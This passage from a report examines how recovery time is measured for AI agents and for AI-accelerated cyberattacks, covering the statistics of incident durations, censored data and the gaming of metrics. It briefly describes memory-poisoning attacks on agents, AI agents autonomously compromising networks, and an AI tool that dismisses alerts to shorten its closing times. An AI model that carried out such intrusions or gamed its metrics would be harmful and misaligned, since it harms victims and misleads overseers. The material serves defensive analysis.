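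Recovery rates also depended heavily on the type of fault they injected. When the prompt warned models about tool failures, they recovered from 81% of temporary faults that produced an error message and 28% of those that returned plausible but wrong data. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%. A test that uses only visible errors will therefore greatly overstate how well agents recover.

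Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured recovery time in seconds after real software crashes. If an agent updates a support ticket and the program crashes before the reply arrives, the agent may not know whether the update went through. Repeating the update could apply it twice, but moving on could leave it undone. Xu replayed recorded model responses, crashed the program at chosen points and compared the program's log with a separate record kept by the system it was changing. The full version of the program recovered in all 138 cases of the dedicated recovery test, with a median time of 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 seconds on Linux.

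This clock starts when the recovery procedure does, so it excludes any time the program spends crashed before that. It also covers only successful recoveries. In a different test, Xu made the program fail to save evidence of its actions, and 75 of 100 actions were still unresolved at the end. None of those 75 affects the median. An agent can also avoid repeating an action without having recovered. In another comparison, with one check switched off, the program never applied an update twice, but after each of 100 crashes it couldn't tell whether the update had happened.

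The clocks in these studies differ at both ends.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical result | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MTTR-A* | Fault detected | Remedy has run | 6.21 s, simulated | Impossible by design |
| Xiao and colleagues | Rule triggered after an action | Repair finished | 17–38 s | Reported as a success rate |
| Bholani | Tool fails | Correct work resumes | Under 1 ms to 2.5 s, calculated | Described as infinite |
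| Duan and colleagues | Error first occurs | Evidence that the error is resolved | 2–3 steps | Reported as a recovery rate |
| Zhu and colleagues | First faulty response | Task completed | Cost from 0 to 1 | Cost of 1 |
| Xu | Recovery procedure begins | Action reaches a final state | 0.28 s or 1.09 s | Left out of the time |

The router is more than a thousand times faster than AIR, but the two do different tasks, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better the router is. The router picks a new tool from a list, while AIR has to find out what an agent has done and undo it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim about recovery state the workload, the software configuration and the timing of the fault, because changing any of them can change the result.

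### What the experiments leave out

Most of these studies measure how software reacts to an injected fault, often one that produces an immediate signal. But an agent may be beyond recovery before anyone sees a problem. *Failure as a Process* (2026) identifies three moments in the failed runs of coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In its main example, the run is lost by step 7, but the error becomes visible only at step 14. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that the decisive step in 47 failed coding runs came at a median of 28% of the way through. Seven of the runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit, so faster repair after detection would not have saved them.

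A fault can also cause delays much longer than the fault itself. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Delaying a single model call by one second lengthened the whole run by 48 seconds on average, with a median of 14 seconds, although a timer on that call would have recorded only the one-second delay.

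Recovery time doesn't account for damage caused by the repair itself. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested whether agents could remove false information that an attacker had planted in their memory while keeping the rest. They did both in 56% of cases. When they failed, it was more often because they lost legitimate memories along with the planted ones. If recovery time is measured only until the planted entry is gone, an agent that erases its whole memory will appear to recover quickly.

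Evidence on recovery is thinnest for attacks against agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on these attacks, counted 452 separate safeguards in the literature, two of which were for recovery.

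## Does recovery time still measure security when AI speeds up the harm?

A shorter mean time to recovery (MTTR) is evidence of better security only if it means less harm. It is weaker evidence when an attacker with AI can do most of the damage before anyone responds. Abid and Nanda call MTTR "ill-suited" to attacks that reach their goal in minutes or even seconds. If they are right, the time defenders spend cleaning up afterwards is a poor guide to how well the organisation protects itself.

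One of the replacements they propose, containment latency, is also a time. It runs from the detection of an attack until the attacker loses access to the AI tools involved. They rate 10 minutes or less as good and more than 20 as poor. In one of the two scenarios they invented to try out their metrics, a contractor who should have lost access to a law firm's files uses Google's Gemini to process more than 200 sensitive documents. The firm takes 18 hours to notice and another 22 minutes to cut off access, but containment latency covers only the 22 minutes, about 2% of the total.

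### How fast attackers have become

The security company CrowdStrike tracks "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another on the network. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

Columbus (2026) reported in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike was moving away from breakout time by late 2026 because there was so little time left to measure. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while human attackers issue dozens. At that rate, an agent takes two minutes to issue the 50 commands a person might type in an hour. Meyers now calls CrowdStrike's old rule for defenders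 "kind of dead". The rule advised them to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in 10 and remediate it in 60.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes a similarly fast case, in which an intruder at an internet provider compromised three servers in 13 minutes. But some attacks by AI agents leave defenders hours to react. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, describes one in which agents mapped a company's network, searched its source code and seized its most powerful credentials in just under ten hours.

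Some widely quoted figures cover narrower cases than they seem to. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives 72 minutes as the median time from break-in to data theft, but in the Unit 42 report that Columbus quotes, that figure applies only to "the fastest cases we investigated". Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time for one criminal group to pass its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, such handovers occurred in only 9% of investigations by Mandiant, the Google incident-response business that supplied the data. They are so quick because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware straight away, which doesn't require AI.

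It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a post by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

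The evidence from 2026 is stronger. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, has 177 entries for 2026 through mid-November, up from 80 for all of 2025. AI acted on its own in only 25 of the 289 attacks listed since 2023, and the list can include only attacks that somebody wrote about. MalwareTech also cited a test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in just 3 of 10 attempts. In December 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run.

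### The case for caring more about recovery

If attackers get in more often, an organisation's losses depend more on what happens after a break-in. Kutscher puts the estimated mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, so on average attackers use a weakness a week before a patch exists. CERT-EU, the team that protects EU institutions, says in its post *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that AI tools now find and exploit weaknesses too quickly for the traditional patching cycle.

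Microsoft's annual security report attributes 24% of incidents in 2026 to attacks on public-facing applications, up from 15% in 2025 (summarised in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). The larger share doesn't prove that these attacks became more common, since the total number of incidents may have changed. Still, ENISA advises organisations to assume that an attacker may already be inside, and to detect, respond to and contain intrusions faster.

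The arithmetic supports this advice. If the number of break-ins a year doubles and nothing else changes, cutting an hour from the average containment time prevents twice as much harm over the year.

### Time, exposure and loss

A simple model shows when each side is right:

loss = harm rate × time to containment + cost of restoration

Exposure is the harm rate, or damage done per minute, multiplied by the time from onset to containment. A team can report exposure as a count of harmful actions, but to add it to the cost of restoration, the team has to put a price on each action.

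Suppose an attacker makes one fraudulent payment a minute and the bank stops the attack after 240 minutes, for a total of 240 payments. If another attacker uses AI to make 20 payments a minute and the bank stops the attack after 30 minutes, the total is 600. The bank contained the second attack in one-eighth of the time, but the harm was 2.5 times as great. To keep the harm at 240 payments, the bank would have to stop the faster attack within 12 minutes.

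Containment time alone is a good enough measure if harm occurs at about the same rate in every incident, because halving the time then halves the exposure. When only some attackers use AI, the rates differ too much to rely on time alone, and the bank needs to compare exposures.

Recovery time is the better measure when the harm has stopped but the service is still down. In *Cyber Resilience*, McDade imagines two financial firms hit by the same ransomware. One restores its critical systems in six hours, and the other spends eleven days rebuilding from untested backups. McDade also calculates that a company with $50 million a year in online sales loses about $5,700 per hour offline. At that rate, the slower firm would lose about $1.5 million more, even if the ransomware had finished encrypting both firms' files within the same few minutes. The real difference would probably be smaller, since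 some customers would come back later.

Abid and Nanda's objection applies when the attacker runs out of things to harm. If a server holds 10,000 customer records and an intruder copies 2,000 a minute, every record is gone after five minutes, and exposure is the same whether the attack is contained after ten minutes or ten hours. But if the intruder needs 29 minutes to reach another server with 10,000 more records, containment after ten minutes would save all of those. The model therefore needs a ceiling, because exposure can't exceed what the attacker can reach. A company that can't respond in five minutes can still lower the ceiling, for example by limiting how many records one account can open.

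### Harm that nobody can undo

Columbus reports that an attacker using AI agents compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took credentials and medical records from at least one. The victims can replace the credentials, but nobody can make the medical records secret again, so recovery time is undefined for a leak like this.

Recording the leak with a recovery time of zero would make it look harmless, and leaving it out would make the average look better than it should, just as leaving out failed recoveries does for agents. A hospital can still report how long it took to restore its computers, as long as it also reports the number of exposed records.

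Containment doesn't end the harm to patients either. Somebody may use a stolen record for blackmail years later, so the price per record has to include future misuse. This price is a rough guess, which is a good reason to publish the count as well.

### How long breaches last

Companies that sell security services collect most of the figures on breach recovery, and the figures are easy to misread. In IBM's 2025 survey, about a third of breached organisations had fully recovered, and 76% of those took more than 100 days. This implies that about 8% of all breached organisations had recovered within 100 days, although some of those still recovering may have had their breach recently. McDade presents the 76% as a share of all breached organisations, which would mean that 24% had recovered within 100 days.

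Ransomware recovery has become harder to predict because attackers now target the backups and storage that victims need to recover, a tactic Kutscher calls "recovery denial". In 2025, ransomware groups deleted backups from cloud storage and encrypted the storage beneath virtual machines, which disables every machine that depends on it. Victims had to pay the ransom or rebuild their systems. A company that has practised only with intact backups may therefore expect to recover in hours but take weeks.

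Faster attackers haven't made intrusions shorter overall. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time from break-in to detection, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days. An intruder can take seconds over each step and still remain inside for a long time, as happened at the German web host Mittwald. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects and went undetected for eight days. Mittwald inferred that the attacker used AI because only a few seconds passed between some of the steps, but Martin notes that conventional scripts can also work that fast.

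The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit, soon noticed it was under attack but couldn't stop the attack quickly. In September 2026, attackers entered its ticketing system through two previously unknown flaws and left the rest of the attack to AI agents. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an agent gained full control within seconds.

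DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. According to Columbus, it then took 19 hours to start responding and another nine to contain the attack, and the volunteers had to assemble in person. Instant detection would have shortened the incident by about 1%, but at Mittwald, faster detection could have saved days.

### Restoring before the intruder has gone

Restoring systems faster is nearly always better after an accidental failure, but after a break-in it can leave the intruder inside. MalwareTech describes how staff wipe and reinstall the computer that raised an alert without realising that the attacker has already used stolen credentials to move to another. Even if staff remove the attacker, the attacker can return with any credentials that haven't been changed. Staff often put off changing them because this can disrupt the services that use them. SANS, a security training organisation,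 asks teams how long it would take to replace every credential, including those used by software, and when they last did it in practice.

Changing passwords isn't always enough. Kutscher reports that some attackers create administrator accounts that get around password changes, and that malware called BRICKSTORM hides in network equipment, where it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

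Restoring a backup made after an intruder got in may also restore whatever they planted. With a median dwell time of 14 days, about half of intruders were inside for at least two weeks before anyone detected them. An older backup is safer but loses more legitimate data.

A team that rushes recovery can destroy the evidence it needs to choose a backup. Wiping a computer removes traces of when the intruder arrived and what they took. Logs may not replace that evidence, because companies commonly keep them for 90 days, while BRICKSTORM has gone undetected for nearly 400.

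Whether to wait depends on how likely the intruder is to return. Suppose a careful restoration takes three days and always removes the intruder. A hasty one takes one day, but if the intruder returns, it adds ten more days of downtime. Because the hasty restoration saves two days but risks ten, it causes more downtime on average once the chance of a return exceeds 20%. At 40%, the expected downtime is five days instead of three. Even then, the hasty restoration would be faster in 60% of incidents.

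Containment involves less of a conflict. A team can disconnect a server within minutes, copy its memory and disk, and bring it back days later. Stevens (2026), in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*, reports similar advice from Amazon's cloud business and the security company Miggo. ENISA still warns that automatic patches may break the systems they are meant to protect. It also warns that committees can't approve changes in the few minutes available during an automated attack. An organisation can avoid part of the approval delay by deciding beforehand which systems its security staff may disconnect without asking.

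### Has AI made defenders faster?

Two industry surveys link AI to a difference of about 80 days in handling security incidents, but in opposite directions. According to Jarroba's *At Machine Speed*, IBM's 2025 survey found that organisations that used AI extensively for security identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner than those that used none, and saved $1.9 million. Fastly, which sells content-delivery and security services, found that "AI-first" businesses in Southeast Asia took around 80 days longer than others to recover from a security incident. iTNews Asia's *AI's hidden resilience tax* puts the gap at 135%, which implies recovery times of roughly 139 days for AI-first businesses and 59 for the others.

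Both findings could be true, since IBM asked about AI in defence and Fastly about businesses built around AI. Neither finding shows that AI caused the difference. Organisations that can afford extensive security AI may also have more staff and better backups. AI-first businesses may be larger, run more complicated systems or have grown faster than their security teams. They may also attract more serious attacks, or apply a stricter definition of recovery. Comparing similar incidents at the same firms before and after they adopted AI would be much better evidence.

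AI could plausibly slow recovery. Fernando Medrano, Fastly's deputy security chief, told iTNews Asia that companies often haven't settled who may switch off a faulty AI feature, and that few people have the skills to investigate one. AI also gives security staff more to read. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94% of them were noise.

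The average time to identify and contain a breach in IBM's surveys reached a nine-year low in 2025, then rose by six days (2.5%) in 2026. Over the same year, the average cost of a breach rose by 12% to $4.99 million, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*. Costs could have grown so much faster than response times because attackers were doing more harm per day, but inflation or a different mix of victims could have had the same effect.

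Faster analysis may also do little to shorten total recovery time because analysis is only one step. MalwareTech points out that if removing an intruder takes 30 minutes and the average breakout takes 29, a human attacker can break out before being removed, even if an AI system assesses alerts in milliseconds. Rehearsals would show teams where the rest of their time goes, but few have rehearsed incidents involving their own AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026) reports from interviews with practitioners that only 4 of 25 organisations had even partly rehearsed an AI or agent incident.

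## What can an average of few and uneven incidents show?

Most incidents are short, and a few last very long. Verica, a company that sells tools for testing software, runs the VOID, a public database of software incidents. Organisations resolved 53% of those incidents within two hours, according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*. One company's status page showed a 116-hour incident that turned out to be an update to its logs. When durations vary this much, a few long incidents largely determine the average.

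Researchers often describe such data with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) applies it to the times engineers take to restore parts of a power grid. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

*Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) uses μ = 4.25 and σ = 1.25 to resemble one company's real incidents, timed in minutes. The median is then 70 minutes and the mean 153. About 73% of incidents are shorter than the mean, and the longest tenth account for almost half of the total time. Someone told that this company's MTTR is two and a half hours will therefore probably overestimate how long a typical incident lasts.

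For users, the same incidents seem longer than the MTTR. An outage of ten hours has 60 times as many minutes in which a user can run into it as an outage of ten minutes. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives the average remaining wait for someone who arrives at a random moment during an outage:

average wait = mean of the squared durations / (2 × mean duration)

With Benninghoff's figures, this comes to about 365 minutes, more than twice the MTTR. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, therefore objects to averages that leave out the longest incidents, because these incidents dominate what customers experience.

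Two systems with the same MTTR can also carry very different risks of a long outage. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), a paper on how insurers can model such outages, compares three distributions of outage length with the same mean. If the mean is 10 hours, the chance that an outage lasts more than 50 hours is about 1 in 24 when outages become less likely to end the longer they last, 1 in 150 when the chance of ending stays constant, and 1 in 15,000 when outages become steadily more likely to end.

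### Can MTTR show that a team has improved?

Organisations mostly use MTTR to check whether a new tool or procedure has made recovery faster. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), the Google engineer Davidovič tested whether it can show this, using 2019 data from three unnamed companies with 103, 173 and 609 incidents. The simulation repeatedly split the incidents at random into two groups, shortened those in one group by 10% and compared the averages. MTTR often failed to show the improvement. When Davidovič shortened nothing, MTTR often appeared to improve or worsen anyway. Medians and 95th percentiles didn't work well either.

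With Benninghoff's distribution, the average of 100 incidents has a standard error of about 30 minutes, twice the 15 minutes that a 10% improvement would save. If a team with 100 incidents a year becomes 10% faster, its MTTR will still rise about a third of the time. If nothing changes, its MTTR will fall by 10% or more about a third of the time, and the team may credit the fall to something it bought that year.

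Courtney Nash, who created the VOID, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports that in a third of the simulations, the shortened incidents had a longer average than the others. In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash showed that only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable answer, and even its results were sometimes wrong.

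Verica concluded in a 2022 report that reliability engineers should retire MTTR as a key metric and instead study individual incidents in depth, including how many people and teams each one involved. Verica has some commercial interest in this advice, because one of the report's sponsors, Jeli, sold software for analysing incidents. But Davidovič had independently reached a similar conclusion about MTTR.

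Verica's report, as quoted in the trade magazine CSO, goes too far in claiming that a 10% cut in incident durations didn't reliably reduce MTTR "regardless of sample size". If durations are lognormal, a large enough sample does reveal the cut. With Benninghoff's distribution, detecting a 10% cut from MTTR 95% of the time would take about 8,800 incidents before the change and as many after it. Few organisations will ever have that many, so the practical advice still holds.

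Verica also found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company rated it, except for a very slight one at two companies. This is good evidence against using MTTR to measure damage, but faster recovery can still be valuable. A company may put twenty engineers on a serious outage and fix it in an hour, then leave a cosmetic fault for a week. The longer incident is less severe, but every extra hour of the serious outage would still have done more harm.

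The dispute continues. On a podcast by Google (2026), Colette Alexander, president of the Resilience in Software Foundation, was upset that a keynote at that year's SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers, had brought back MTTR. Alexander argued that many engineers have seen a three-week incident that hardly affected the business and a ten-minute one that hurt it badly.

### How many incidents are enough?

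Benninghoff agrees that the mean is misleading but thinks it is a mistake to stop measuring durations and better to ask how large an improvement has to be before the data can show it. To find out, Benninghoff simulated two groups of incidents, shortened those in one group, and counted how often a standard statistical test (a t-test on the logarithms of the durations, at the 5% level) detected the difference.

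| Incidents in each group | True reduction | How often the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |

Benninghoff treats 100 incidents as roughly a year's worth for one organisation. A team that halves its recovery time can therefore show the improvement with a year of data from before the change and a year from after, but showing a 10% improvement would take 80 years.

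Davidovič had found that about 500 incidents were enough to detect a 10% cut with the same kind of average, compared with Benninghoff's 4,000. Much of the gap could come from their different definitions of detection. With 500 incidents per group, the average moves in the right direction about 91% of the time, but the difference passes Benninghoff's significance test only about 27% of the time. A manager who only needs a reasonable guess can accept the weaker evidence, but a company should have stronger evidence before it publishes the improvement as a fact.

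Both used the geometric mean for these results, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the durations and converting the result back into minutes. In a lognormal distribution this gives the median. A single very long incident affects the geometric mean much less than it affects MTTR, so the geometric mean needs less than half as much data. However, it can improve while customers are worse off. Suppose a team has three incidents of 10 minutes and one of 1,000 in one year, then three of 5 minutes and one of 2,000 the next. The geometric mean falls from 32 minutes to 22, although total downtime almost doubles.

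AI may speed up some repairs so much that a small number of incidents is enough to show the improvement. Sangfor's automated system cut the time to repair the company's filter by 60% to 82%. If the repair times varied as much as those in Benninghoff's model, detecting a 60% cut would take about 50 incidents per group, and detecting an 82% cut would take about 15.

Smaller changes are much harder to distinguish from chance. The rise from 32 to 49 hours that Ranganathan and colleagues found at Microsoft is based on about 52 serious incidents a month. If recovery times there varied as much as in Benninghoff's model, a change at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five, so the rise alone is weak evidence that anything changed. Even at that rate, the platform would need more than six years to collect 4,000 incidents.

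Breaches are rarer still. Benninghoff cites an estimate by the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, that an organisation has a large public breach about once every 3 to 10 years. At that rate, one organisation would need at least 300 years to collect data on 100 breaches.

Benninghoff's solution is to pool organisations. Eighty organisations with 100 incidents each would supply 8,000 in a year, with 40 organisations in each group. The calculation assumes that all 80 would have the same distribution of incident lengths if nothing had changed, but organisations have different systems and different ideas of when an incident ends. Suppose an organisation's typical incident length commonly differs from the average organisation's by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. The chance of detecting a 10% difference between the two groups then drops from 96% to about 15%, because each group has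 only 40 independent samples of the variation between organisations. Following the same 40 organisations for a year before and a year after a change would avoid most of this problem, since each would be compared with itself.

Pooling works better when differences are large. Benninghoff points to DORA's 2024 survey of 3,000 people, in which the answer options for recovery time range from an hour to a day, a week, a month and a year. Even if respondents estimate badly, few will confuse an hour with a week.

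### What if the longest incidents are longer still?

All these sample sizes depend on the assumption that recovery times follow a lognormal distribution. Verica found in 2022 that this distribution fitted some organisations but not others, and Brooker doubts that it is a good choice for recovery times. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR*, a post on a blog about software failures, argues that durations follow a power law, which would make extremely long incidents much more common than under a lognormal distribution.

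A lognormal distribution and a power law can look alike until the incidents get very long. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016) explains that the lognormal falls towards zero considerably faster. In Benninghoff's lognormal distribution, about 1 in 460 incidents longer than 1,000 minutes also exceeds 10,000 minutes. With the power law that Surfing Complexity used, about 1 in 11 does, and about 1 in 11 of those would also exceed 100,000 minutes.

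Surfing Complexity simulated a service with 25 incidents a month, drawing every recovery time from the same distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. MTTR was below 5 minutes in the first two months. It jumped to about 12 in the third, improved until the eighth, stayed low until the eleventh and became much worse in the twelfth. A manager could easily find a reason for each change, although all of them were random. In most months, MTTR was far below the true mean because the rare, long incidents that raise the mean hadn't happened yet.

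More data hardly helps with this power law. Halving the typical error of the average takes about 24 million times as many incidents, compared with four times as many for a lognormal distribution. If the tail were slightly heavier, with probability falling in inverse proportion to the square of the duration or more slowly, the distribution would have no finite mean, and the average would tend to keep growing as incidents accumulated.

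Surfing Complexity says that the simulation doesn't show that real incidents follow a power law, but suggests that an organisation's data may follow one if a small number of long incidents account for most of its total downtime. This check is too weak to distinguish a power law from a lognormal distribution, because the longest tenth of incidents account for about half of the total in Benninghoff's lognormal model and would account for 59% if σ were 1.5. Telling the two apart requires many very long incidents, which an organisation with few incidents won't have.

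If a team caps durations, for example by counting every incident longer than 30 days as exactly 30 days, the average is always finite and settles much sooner. Unlike deleting the longest incidents, capping keeps them in the count. It also suits incidents that are still open, since nobody knows their full duration.

### Incidents that are still open

Some incidents will still be open when an analyst collects the data. Leaving out these censored incidents makes recovery look faster than it is, because long incidents are the most likely to be open when the data is collected. It can also create a false trend of improvement. An incident that began in October can have a recorded recovery time of at most three months on 31 December, so the latest quarter will tend to seem to have the fastest recovery.

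Suppose a company has had seven incidents. Five have closed, after 2, 5, 9, 30 and 400 hours, and two are still open after 20 and 700 hours. The closed incidents have a median of 9 hours and a mean of 89. Counting the open incidents as if they ended today raises the median to 20 hours and the mean to 167, but these figures are also too low because neither incident has ended.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it with the Kaplan–Meier method. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses it to estimate how long security weaknesses remain in software. Let S(t) be the share of incidents still open after t hours. At each time tᵢ when an incident closes, the analyst counts the incidents that closed then (dᵢ) and those that had lasted at least that long (nᵢ), and multiplies:

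S(t) = Π (over all tᵢ ≤ t) of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The table applies this to the seven incidents. Its last column multiplies each share by the number of hours until the next row.

| Hours | Incidents that lasted this long | What happens | Share still open afterwards | Hours × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | All begin | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7 | One closes | 86% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 6 | One closes | 71% | 2.9 |
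| 9 | 5 | One closes | 57% | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4 | Records of one open incident stop | 57% | 5.7 |
| 30 | 3 | One closes | 38% | 141.0 |
| 400 | 2 | One closes | 19% | 57.1 |
| 700 | 1 | Records of the other open incident stop | 19% | |

The incident that is open at 20 hours counts as open until then and drops out of the calculation afterwards. That leaves three incidents at 30 hours, so the closure then removes a third of the remaining 57%. In effect, the method assumes that the dropped incident will behave like the others that lasted at least 20 hours.

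The median is the time at which the share first drops to 50% or below, here 30 hours, more than three times the closed-only figure. The mean is the area under the curve, which is the sum of the last column, about 218 hours. The true mean is higher because this sum covers only the first 700 hours and the last incident is still open. How much longer that incident lasts doesn't affect the median. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of weaknesses in shared JavaScript code, notes that extreme or heavily censored cases affect the median less. But the median exists only if at least half of the incidents eventually close. The web agents that recovered from 33% of their errors have no median recovery time if the unrecovered errors are included.

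The method corrects a bias but adds no information. With seven incidents, a rough 95% interval for the share of incidents still open after 30 hours runs from near zero to 77%.

The Kaplan–Meier method also works for detection delays. In *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) studied software that watches a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data change. The usual average delay counts only the cases in which the alarm went off before the recording ended. Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting recordings short biases this average downwards at least as much as it biases the Kaplan–Meier estimate. With the usual average, a monitor for a misbehaving model could have an average delay of one hour even if it missed most faults.

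Their proof assumes that the reason a record stops has nothing to do with how long the case would have lasted. This holds when an incident is still open only because of the day the analyst collected the data. If a team removed an incident from its records because it was too hard to fix, the assumption fails and the method will underestimate recovery time.

Kaplan–Meier needs a start time for every incident, and for many AI failures that time is a guess. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) faces a similar problem with weaknesses in the Linux operating system. It measures from the code change that seems to have introduced each weakness and treats these dates as approximations.

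### How AI changes which incidents get counted

MTTR can move a long way without anyone recovering faster or slower, because the set of incidents in the average has changed.

MTTR leaves out faults that begin and end between tests, so it depends on how often a team tests its model. For ordinary outages, *A note on "The Need for End-to-End Evaluation of Cloud Availability"* (2014) calculates the chance that a check every T minutes misses an outage of L minutes as 1 − L/T, if L is less than T. The same formula applies to faults in a model's behaviour. A daily test will miss three quarters of faults that last six hours and then disappear, for example because a provider quietly reverses an update. Suppose half of a model's faults last 6 hours and half last 48. The true average is 27 hours, but the faults that a daily test catches average about 40. If the team switches to hourly tests, its MTTR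 will fall to 27 hours even if faults last as long as before.

More sensitive tests can raise MTTR by finding older faults. Suppose a team has had ten incidents of two hours each. It then builds a better test, finds a fault that began 90 days ago, and repairs it within an hour. Measured from onset, the team's MTTR rises from 2 hours to 198, and a manager who looks only at MTTR may conclude that the test was a bad investment. Measuring from detection would avoid the jump, but would also hide the three months in which the model was faulty.

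Automation can raise the MTTR of staff by taking easy incidents away from them. Ontinue's *Security Theatre* reports that the company, which monitors customers' networks, resolved 97% of their incidents automatically in 2025 and that its experts spent time on only about 3%. Suppose that staff used to handle 100 incidents, of which 97 took 10 minutes and 3 took 10 hours, for an MTTR of 28 minutes. If software now resolves each of the 97 in a minute, the MTTR for all incidents falls to 19 minutes, while the MTTR for those that staff handle rises to 10 hours, even though the staff work no slower than before. If the company instead prevents the 97 incidents, its overall MTTR rises to 10 hours, although its customers are better off than if staff or software had resolved them.

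The mix of incidents also changes when a company adds AI products. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found significant differences in mitigation times between Microsoft's language-model services and its other cloud services. If ordinary incidents take 2 hours to recover from and AI incidents take 4, a company's MTTR will rise from 2.2 to 2.8 hours when its share of AI incidents grows from 10% to 40%, even though the recovery time for each kind stays the same.

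When many companies depend on one AI provider, a single fault can enter a survey dozens of times. In a hypothetical survey of 50 companies, 40 were affected by the same ten-hour failure at their provider, and the other 10 each had a one-hour incident of their own. The average across companies is 8.2 hours. If the provider's failure counts once, the average is 1.8 hours. The higher figure fairly describes what these companies went through, but it is based on 11 separate events. Without the provider's failure, the next year's average could drop to one hour, which a reader might mistake for an 88% improvement by the industry.

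The 40 companies wouldn't all report ten hours, either. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* distinguishes between the provider's interruption, the time before a customer starts its backup plan, and the time the customer needs to return to full capacity once the provider is back. Only the last two depend on the customer, so a comparison of customers' recovery skills should leave out the interruption they all shared.

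Finally, AI systems change too quickly for a team to collect enough incidents on each version. A team with 100 incidents a year that replaces its model every three months will have about 25 incidents per version. Even if a new model halves recovery time, Benninghoff's test would detect the change in only about half of cases. Combining several versions gives a larger sample, but a difference in MTTR could then come from differences in how the versions fail, or from changes to the team's tests or violation limit.

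### When MTTR becomes a target

People also change the sample deliberately, or because their managers reward them for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that analysts judged by how quickly they close tickets may dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. If one of those alerts was a real break-in, the average counts it as resolved in five minutes while the intruder is still in the network. Similarly, a company that chooses an AI tool for its closing times may end up with the one that dismisses the most alerts.

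Pressure to lower the average also pushes teams towards easy work. Splunk's *Busywork Is Breaking the SOC* observes that analysts can close hundreds of low-priority tickets and face the same risk the next day. Splunk sells software to security teams, but de Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, also warn that MTTR creates perverse incentives when incidents are rare. With few incidents, reclassifying one or two can be enough to meet a target.

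Di Chiappari's *Rethinking MTTR* describes two more tricks: splitting a large incident into several and marking problems as resolved too early. The table shows how each would affect a team with ten five-hour incidents.

| What the team does | Incidents recorded | MTTR | Total hours recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records them honestly | 10 | 5 hours | 50 |
| Splits each into five parts | 50 | 1 hour | 50 |
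| Also declares 90 trivial one-minute events | 100 | 31 minutes | 51.5 |
| Closes each after one hour, with the fault still present | 10 | 1 hour | 10 |

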